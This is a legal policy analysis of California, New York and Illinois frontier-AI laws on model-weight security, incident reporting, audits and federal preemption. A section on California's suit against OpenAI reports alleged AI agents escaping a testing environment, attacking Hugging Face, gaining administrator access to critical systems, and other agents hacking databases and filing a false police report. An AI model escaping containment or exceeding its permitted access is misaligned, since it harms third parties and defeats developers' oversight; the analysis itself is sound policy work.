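Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

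*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in the text AGORA reproduces, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

New York and Illinois copied that clause word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that closely resembles California's. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

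| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample duty:** protect weights to a set standard | No, but a large developer must follow its own plan | No, but a large developer must follow its own plan | No, but a large developer must follow its own plan |
| **Sample duty:** admit government inspectors | No | No | No, but a large developer must hire a private auditor every year |
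| **Sample duty:** report a theft within 72 hours | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | Within 72 hours, if the theft causes death or injury | Within 72 hours, if the theft causes death or injury |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
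| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for plans and audits |

The words "comply with" make the plan binding, as it would be under the FRONTIER Act, but the company still chooses what to promise. In California and Illinois, a developer must describe how it "approaches" weight security, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" it. New York's wording should produce longer documents, but a detailed description of weak security would still satisfy the law.

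The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. If it describes the weights, the clause covers nearly every closed model, since the developer never releases the weights. If it describes the model, the duty ends when the developer launches a product based on it. The first reading makes more sense because a thief can copy the weights just as easily after the launch. The states could avoid the problem by adopting the FRONTIER Act's phrase, "nonpublic model weights".

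Another gap in New York's law is that it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It plainly covers a chatbot sold to New Yorkers, but it might not cover a more capable model that its developer keeps on servers in another state, unless some of the work on it happens in a New York office.

### Thefts that nobody has to report

Statutes in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report access to a frontier model's weights, or the copying or alteration of them, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them to read other governments' mail without killing or injuring anyone, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states, even if it discovered the theft the same day.

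A report made after somebody is hurt can do little to contain the damage, and the developer may never learn that an attack on a hospital three years later involved its model. A separate provision requires a developer to warn an authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

The definitions also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes more than $1 billion in lost property when a model acts without human oversight. None of the three laws counts a fall in the value of the company's shares as lost property. If a model stole its own weights, the developer might have to report it, though the developer could argue that it still had the original copy and had lost nothing. This provision wouldn't apply if a human spy took the weights.

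New York could perhaps require developers to report all thefts of model weights without a new statute. The amended RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency", and this one seems to qualify. A developer would object that the legislature chose to limit reportable thefts to those that hurt somebody, and that an office can't reverse that choice by regulation. The legislative history supports this objection, because the version passed in June 2025 also covered thefts that only increased the risk of serious harm, and the amendment removed them.

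The penalties also have a gap, because every frontier developer must report incidents but all three laws fine only large ones. Birch, the hypothetical laboratory that spends billions and earns almost nothing, would have to report incidents but would face no specific penalty for failing to. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

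California and Illinois protect some employees who might expose a cover-up. If an employee's job includes managing these risks, a frontier developer of any size may not punish them for telling the attorney general that the company has broken the law. A security engineer at Birch would probably qualify. New York's amended act has no such provision.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's was dropped from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. A Michigan bill would also require audits, but it is not close to passing.

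Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its plan and examines its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier models. The rules on independence and access closely match those in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must publish the report within 30 days and send a copy to the state.

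The company can first remove anything from the audit report that would endanger its cybersecurity, and the Act gives officials access only to the report "with redactions". The company will have most reason to remove the passages on how well it guards its weights. State officials could therefore learn that an auditor found a serious deviation without learning what it was. A state inspector would have seen the evidence directly.

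### The bill that came closest

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill much closer to the sample duty. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million, to take "reasonable" measures to secure them, taking into account threats as serious as foreign state hackers. Developers would also have had to report any theft of weights within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt, and hire an auditor every year.

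Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. That is a reasonable criticism of a law meant to cover every kind of AI harm, but a weaker one of the provisions on theft, since a thief with limited time would presumably start with the most capable model. The bill combined those provisions with a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely, which CSIS notes was among its most controversial parts. No legislature has since passed the theft provisions on their own.

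### California's suit against OpenAI

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, though private groups can accuse a company of breaking the law. In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated it when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental models, escaped a flawed testing environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI had removed safeguards it builds into its public models. In the preceding weeks it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, and it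 learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

The state also says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Agents also obtained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's critical systems. If that access had included the weight store, the agents could have taken the weights, although the state doesn't allege in its introduction that they did.

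OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. Hugging Face gave a fairly mild account, concluding that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

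The complaint's title page lists two legal bases, neither of which is SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance law, which deals with conduct that interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as breathing clean air.

SB 53 would make a poor lead claim. The attack killed and injured nobody and didn't do $1 billion of damage, so it may not have been a reportable incident. The most likely basis for a claim is SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. But the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, and the parties could argue at length about whether OpenAI's test was one.

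The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies. If any of those policies belong to the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53, violating them broke that law.

Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any resulting profits, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once per defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. Courts can count differently when a company misleads the public. In 2022, a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000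 violations of this law and a related false-advertising law.

The deception claim looks easier to prove. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and a company that learns of an escape from the victim was not overseeing the test closely. But OpenAI could stop the deception by promising less, so the state probably needs to win on nuisance or unfairness to make it contain its agents better.

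California courts have taken a broad view of nuisance. In 2017 an appeals court made three companies pay towards removing lead paint from older houses because they had promoted it decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous. Other states are more cautious. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, reasoning that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI's case differs from both because the alleged harm came from its own testing, which is more like a factory letting fumes drift over its neighbours. Its best defence may be that the agents attacked particular companies and didn't interfere with a right shared by the public.

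If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests and accept an outside monitor. That security requirement would be enforceable, but it would apply to only one company and might come years after the attack.

### A suit to halt frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to halt the development of frontier models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and brings only unfair competition claims. The plaintiffs argue that July's attack was part of a pattern that included an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

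Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement that California's voters added to the Unfair Competition Law for private plaintiffs in 2004. They may be able to do so, because the state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to respond to a threat to its mission. They would then have to persuade a trial judge to stop an industry that the legislature had chosen to regulate through published plans. Even a judge who accepted every factual allegation might well order better containment instead.

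SB 53 makes its duties "cumulative", meaning that they add to whatever other law already requires, so companies can't defend themselves simply by showing that they obey the act. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law contain the same provision.

### What ordinary state law can require

A state doesn't need an AI statute to take a developer to court. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the state's Unfair Competition Law as deliberately broad, so that it can reach new forms of misconduct. Florida is suing OpenAI under its own consumer protection act and judge-made common law (Florida Attorney General). Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT before California filed its complaint. Pennsylvania, which has no frontier model law, joined a coalition of states demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania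 Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

Consumer law has produced detailed security duties before, usually through settlements. After hackers stole guest records from Marriott, the company agreed in 2024 to pay $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia, run a security programme with specified safeguards, and have an independent assessor examine it every two years for 20 years. But that case concerned a breach of customers' personal data, for which many of those states require reasonable security. Model weights are a developer's own property, so an attorney general would more likely have to show that the developer had lied about protecting them.

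Tort law lets people sue over injuries that others cause, even if nobody lied. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) shows the usual range of claims. It accuses OpenAI of designing a defective product, failing to warn about it and acting negligently, or without reasonable care. It also alleges "negligent undertaking", which means taking on the job of protecting others and doing it badly.

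Judges have a rough formula for reasonable care, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a control on copying weights costs $20 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a theft that would do $5 billion of damage from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year, so a developer that skipped it would look careless. But nobody knows the probability of a theft by a foreign state, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much the strongest measures would help.

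Hand also wrote the classic opinion rejecting the defense that a company's competitors are no better. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried such radios, but in 1932 Hand's court held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise find SL3 inadequate even if every frontier developer had stopped there, so Pusateri's point about the other laboratories would be of limited use in such a case.

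Liability of this kind gives developers a reason to spend on security, but it applies only after someone traces an injury to a stolen model. A plaintiff can demand documents once a suit is under way, which is a kind of inspection. An attorney general can demand them earlier with a subpoena, as Bonta did on 30 September. He complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

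### What a governor can order

A governor acting without the legislature is in much the same position as a president. In September 2023 Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on generative AI, which required state agencies to analyse the threat to California's energy infrastructure, write guidelines for buying AI, and train their staff. It required nothing of OpenAI or Anthropic, although both are based in San Francisco. Like the federal order of June 2026, it contains a clause that denies outsiders any right to enforce it.

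California Governor Gavin Newsom could order state agencies to buy models only from developers that meet Security Level 3 (SL3), but a developer could avoid the requirement by not selling to the state. He would need a statute to require SL3 of companies that don't sell to the state. SB 53 doesn't give him this power, because it leaves enforcement to the attorney general. California's voters elect the attorney general separately, and the governor can't dismiss them.

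A governor may have more power than a president in an emergency. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor use all of the state's police power during a declared state of emergency, and it lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes. Governor Gavin Newsom used the Act in March 2020 to order most Californians to stay at home. If stolen model weights were being used to shut down the state's hospitals, the governor could probably order a developer to secure its remaining copies immediately. The governor would have to end the emergency as soon as conditions allowed, so the Act couldn't support a permanent standard. Governors elsewhere may have less power. Michigan's supreme court struck down one of that state's emergency laws in October 2020 because it gave the governor too much of the legislature's power.

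## Conflicts between state and federal law

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but Congress has not passed a law on the security of frontier models. California can therefore enforce SB 53 now, and New York and Illinois can start enforcing most of their laws in January 2027. The Trump administration has spent a year looking for ways to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress, but it has had little success in court so far.

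### Three ways federal law displaces state law

Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". Suppose a state required every frontier developer doing business there to protect its weights to SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Congress could displace that rule in three ways.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. If a federal AI statute forbade states to regulate the protection of model weights, it would clearly preempt the SL3 rule.

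Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room, even for rules that agree with the federal ones. It doesn't require a clause that expressly overrides state law. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, although it let California stop new plants for economic reasons. If Congress set up a federal licence for frontier data centres, with its own standards and inspectors, a court might strike down a state rule requiring SL3 even if the federal standard was also SL3.

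Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, a developer couldn't obey both a federal rule that kept its weights on an isolated network and a state rule that required a live connection from that network to the state's monitoring office. Obstruction is harder to identify. In 2000 the Supreme Court threw out a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag in a 1987 car, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. A federal rule that deliberately offered developers a choice of protections could likewise displace a state rule requiring one of them. A state rule that is merely stricter usually causes no conflict. If the federal rule required SL2 and the state rule required SL3, a developer could obey both by meeting SL3.

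Judges usually presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. The Supreme Court has dropped that presumption for statutes with an express preemption clause, so the clause's exact wording matters a great deal.

### Why an order needs a statute behind it

Article VI does not mention executive orders. In 2005 President George W. Bush signed a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's ruling that entitled 51 Mexican prisoners to have their cases reconsidered, and Texas refused. Although Bush had a strong foreign-policy reason for the memorandum, the Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), because the president couldn't turn a treaty obligation that judges had no power to enforce into law binding on a state.

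The president has slightly more power over state law when he makes an agreement with another country. In 2003 the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that presidential agreements with Germany and other countries overrode a California law forcing insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies. An administration might argue that state AI laws interfere with foreign policy in the same way, but it would need something more definite than a general wish to beat China.

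An agency's regulation can displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs several agencies to look for such a power. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and tells officials to act against state laws that conflict with it. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out that the order itself doesn't preempt any state law and couldn't.

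A draft leaked in November criticised SB 53 by name, but the signed order names only Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. Bullock thought the change made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53.

### The litigation task force

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that the laws burden interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them, and it allows any other argument the Attorney General finds. Bullock doubted that the task force would have much to do, because there were few federal AI regulations that could preempt state laws, and a company with a good case could already have sued.

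Elon Musk's xAI challenged Colorado's AI act in court on 9 April 2026, and about two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between races and sexes while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. This is neither of the arguments that the order suggests, and it wouldn't work against a rule on securing model weights, because such a rule doesn't classify anybody by race or sex.

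No court has ruled on the dispute over Colorado's AI law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that on 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court nothing to decide. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, and the law firm expects xAI and the department to challenge it too. The legal news site LawFuel reports that the pause on enforcement also covers the replacement.

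The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a ruling. This is weak evidence of the task force's strength, because Polis had long criticised the act he signed and had supported federal preemption to get rid of it. In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view. Neither case concerns a frontier safety law.

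### The Commerce Department's list and federal grants

The order also told the Secretary of Commerce to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. This requires little legal authority, because the list only states the department's opinion and binds nobody, but other parts of the order depend on it. The list was due on 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and the department had still not published it by about May, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

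Under the order, states on the list are supposed to lose some of their money from a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme. This applies to the money that states don't need for building networks, which Bullock puts at more than $21 billion. Other agencies must consider whether to withhold discretionary grants from states with disfavoured AI laws, or to require those states to promise not to enforce the laws while the grant lasts.

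Congress can attach conditions to federal money if they are clear, related to the purpose of the grant and not so severe that a state has no real choice. An agency can add a condition only if Congress has authorized it to. The order's rationale is that differing AI laws threaten the spread of broadband, a connection Bullock finds hard to take seriously. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down a similar attempt to condition transport grants on cooperation with immigration enforcement.

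Congress's record also weakens the administration's case. In 2025 it considered using broadband money to persuade states not to regulate AI, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposed moratorium from a budget bill. Rejecting a proposal is weaker evidence than passing a law against it, but the Supreme Court counted a rejected proposal against Truman in the steel case. However, the broadband statute makes the programme's decisions very hard to challenge, because it limits review mainly to corruption, fraud and misconduct. States might avoid this limit by arguing that the department went beyond the statute altogether.

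The funding condition applies to no state until Commerce publishes its list. Even so, Bullock thought this part of the order had the most potential to affect state legislation, because a state might drop a bill to avoid years of litigation over its grants. California and New York can bear that risk more easily than smaller, poorer states.

The administration can influence a state without withholding money. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he withdrew the bill after the White House called it unfixable, but he plans to reintroduce it next session.

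### The two commissions

Section 6 of the order, the part closest to the sample duty, directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. If valid, the standard could displace state rules on reporting stolen weights.

The FCC would probably rely on section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars states from blocking companies from offering telecommunications. Industry groups have urged the commission to apply the section to state AI laws, PYMNTS reports. But AI isn't a telecommunications service, and requiring Anthropic to report a theft doesn't stop any company from offering one. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* reports that the attorneys general made much the same point to the commission. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who supports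 preemption, considers this route futile, Bullock notes. After Trump signed the order, chairman Brendan Carr said the commission would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. His 90-day deadline starts only when Commerce publishes its list.

The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a different argument, that a state law requiring a chatbot to distort the truth might force a company to break the federal ban on deceiving consumers. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement based on this argument. The FTC (2026) described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

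Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* observes that the commission has framed its statement as guidance rather than a rule. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that it can't preempt state laws that Congress has left alone. Bullock had already made a more basic objection to the argument by noting that Colorado's original act banned only discrimination that was already unlawful and didn't require any false answer. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Even if a court accepted the theory, that would not affect a duty to guard weights, because guarding weights doesn't change a model's answers.

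### The request to Congress

The order's last substantive part directs White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law. This part has the strongest legal basis, because Congress can preempt state AI laws. The White House published the recommendation on 20 March 2026, but it has no force unless Congress enacts it, which Congress hasn't done. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans Press National AI Framework to Preempt States*, the White House argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". EPIC objected that the recommendation was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

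### Pigs, cantaloupes and model weights

Courts can also strike down a state law when Congress has not legislated on the subject. They read the clause that lets Congress regulate interstate commerce as an implied limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The December order relies on this doctrine for its objection that state laws regulate beyond state borders.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, and the producers argued that the ban would force farmers across the country to rebuild their barns, but they did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers. The Court upheld the dismissal of their case. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the main concern of the dormant Commerce Clause is discrimination against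 out-of-state businesses, and that a state law isn't invalid just because it changes how people behave elsewhere.

An older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), still applies alongside that rule. In *Pike*, the Court struck down an Arizona requirement to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, holding that even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* accepted this test but disagreed about whether the pork producers had shown a heavy enough burden.

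A state rule requiring SL3 would resemble the pork law, but its effects outside the state would be harder to avoid. A farmer can keep just some pigs in larger pens for Californian customers, but securing a model's weights in California does little good if a thief can steal the same weights from a server in Texas. The rule would therefore in practice govern the developer's operations nationwide, unless the developer left the California market.

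The rule would probably survive anyway. It would treat Californian and Texan developers alike, and many of the companies bearing the cost are Californian. If frontier developers are already at roughly SL3, the added burden would be fairly small, while the benefit is protection from attacks that could close hospitals or cut off power. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that laws like New York's are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that weighing costs against benefits is the legislature's job, and *Ross* gives him good support. A rule requiring SL5 would be riskier for the state because it would impose an enormous cost for measures whose value experts dispute.

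California should still apply the rule only to developers that train, store or sell models in the state, since a company with no connection to California would have a strong case against it. State officials also can't enter a building in Texas on their own authority, but California could make independent certification a condition of selling models in California, as it does for pork from out-of-state farms.

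Incompatible state rules would be the biggest danger. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on lorries, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. If one state required developers to keep weights entirely offline and another required a live link for its inspectors, a court might well strike down at least one of the rules. The three existing frontier laws do not conflict in this way, because a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty.

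Congress can pass a statute prohibiting state rules that the dormant Commerce Clause would allow, or authorizing state rules that the clause would otherwise bar.

### What Congress can't order states to do

Congress can override state law, but it can't order state governments to carry out federal policy. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which arose from New Jersey's attempt to legalise sports betting, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising it. Congress could have banned sports betting directly, but it had instead told state legislatures what laws they could pass. The Court had already held in 1997 that Congress couldn't make local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

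The Court gave practical reasons as well as constitutional ones. If the federal government orders a state to enforce a federal programme, voters may not know which government to blame for it. Congress can also ignore the cost when the states are paying.

Congress couldn't order California to send its own inspectors into data centres, or order New York's financial regulator to collect federal theft reports. Congress could instead send federal inspectors, pay states that volunteer, or let state officials enforce the federal law if they want to. The FRONTIER Act takes the last approach by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and sue developers.

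The Court also said in *Murphy* that a valid preemption clause must regulate private parties, either by restricting them or by giving them rights. The clause in the airline law is addressed to the states, but it gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. The FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test because it sets duties for developers and protects them from additional state duties on the same subjects. A bare ban on state AI laws would be easier to challenge, although its defenders could argue that it gives developers a similar right to operate free of those laws.

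### A pause, a ceiling and a floor

In Congress, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. In July, the FRONTIER Act instead proposed a federal ceiling, which state requirements could not exceed, on a few subjects. In November, Representative Trahan's revision and two rival bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, all proposed a federal floor, which would let states set stricter requirements.

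The table assumes that the final federal law would keep the July bill's main duties, including reporting any theft of weights within 72 hours.

| State law | June draft: three-year pause | July bill: ceiling | November proposals: floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Most duties paused | Plans and incident reports displaced; whistleblower protection probably stays | Weaker theft reporting gives way; whistleblower protection stays |
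| New York's RAISE Act | Most duties paused | Plans and incident reports displaced | Weaker theft reporting gives way; the duty to describe security "in detail" probably stays |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Most duties paused | Plans, audits and incident reports displaced; whistleblower protection probably stays | Weaker theft reporting gives way; audits stay where they are stricter than federal ones |

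Trahan's office said in June that the state frontier laws would be "federalized", but the draft doesn't distinguish this from preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), likewise read the draft as possibly displacing all three laws. The draft would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data.

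Replacing state rules with the federal draft would have had mixed effects on theft reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. But the draft also covered incidents in which no one was hurt, so developers would have had to report many thefts that the state laws don't cover.

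The draft could also have made a state rule on weight security unenforceable while a model was in training but enforceable after deployment, even though the developer was guarding the same file in the same building. This is because it defined development as what a developer does before deployment, and it exempted laws on "post-deployment activities".

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan described it as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A state could argue that "new" means enacted after the federal law, which would leave all three measures unaffected. The sponsor's description suggests otherwise, and a court would have to decide how much weight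 to give it.

The three areas don't include the protection of weights itself. A state could argue that the bill stops it from demanding a published plan or an audit but leaves it free to require SL3. It might also be able to send its own inspectors, since a government official isn't a third-party auditor in the usual sense. A developer would answer that a state standard obstructs a federal scheme built on company plans. The state seems to have the better argument about the standard, because Congress would have listed the subjects it wanted to close off and left this one out. The July ceiling might therefore displace the weaker duties that states have already enacted but still let them require SL3, a stronger duty that no state has tried.

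Trahan's summary of section 9 mentions no expiry date, but Keith reports that on 1 December Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Under a federal floor, a state law more protective than the federal one would survive. But a state's audit might cover more subjects than the federal audit and happen half as often, so Congress would need to say whether courts should compare whole laws or single duties, and who decides. Federal health-privacy rules have used such a test for years and define in detail when a state rule counts as stricter. Broadband Breakfast expects the question to move in January to a House with a Democratic majority, which makes a floor more likely there than it was in July.

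### One national rule or several

The argument for a single rule is unusually strong for weight security, because a developer can't secure its weights separately for each state. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology industry group CCIA, warned at the December panel that states might define AI products differently and that the cost would fall hardest on small companies. That concern matters less here, since few small companies train models using more than 10^26 operations. But even a large developer would waste money proving the same security to several states in different formats.

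Bullock makes a better case based on expertise. Illinois's audit law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, and developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum requirements for their work. The federal government also knows far more about foreign spies than any state does. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development*, 2026).

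Fiefia defends the states as "laboratories of democracy", and frontier law has followed that pattern so far. California wrote SB 53, New York and Illinois copied much of it, and the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word. Bullock notes that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a very thin plan, a weakness that suggests a federal law needs minimum standards. Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and weight theft is probably one of them.

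State law is also a backup if federal enforcement fails. The federal chemical-security law let states set stricter rules unless they actually conflicted with the federal ones, so a state could protect its own plants after the federal programme lapsed in 2023. A federal ceiling on state rules removes that backup, at least while the federal statute remains in force. If a president left the inspectors' posts empty, developers would face little federal enforcement and states couldn't impose rules of their own.

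Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Bullock would accept a federal limit on state rules if it displaced state duties only where federal law imposed comparable ones. Congress could combine the two ideas for the security of model weights. Federal law would serve as a minimum that states could exceed until a federal security standard was in force and funded inspectors were checking compliance, after which states could no longer set their own standards.

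## What cities and counties can require

California has barred its cities, including San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, from writing their own safety rules for frontier developers. Illinois has a broader ban, and New York's law doesn't mention local rules. Most cities still control their land, their buildings and their own purchases. They can use that control to make a data centre harder to break into, but it gives them little power over how developers secure model weights.

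### Where local power comes from

The US Constitution doesn't mention cities or counties. Each state decides what its local governments may do, usually through one of two approaches.

Virginia follows Dillon's rule, under which a city or county has only the powers that the state has granted it, those the grant clearly implies, and those it can't function without. If a court is unsure whether a power exists, it rules against the local government. Loudoun County, outside Washington, has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and state law lets the county decide where they can be built. But Virginia hasn't given its counties power over how private companies protect model weights, so Loudoun can't order a developer to reach SL3.

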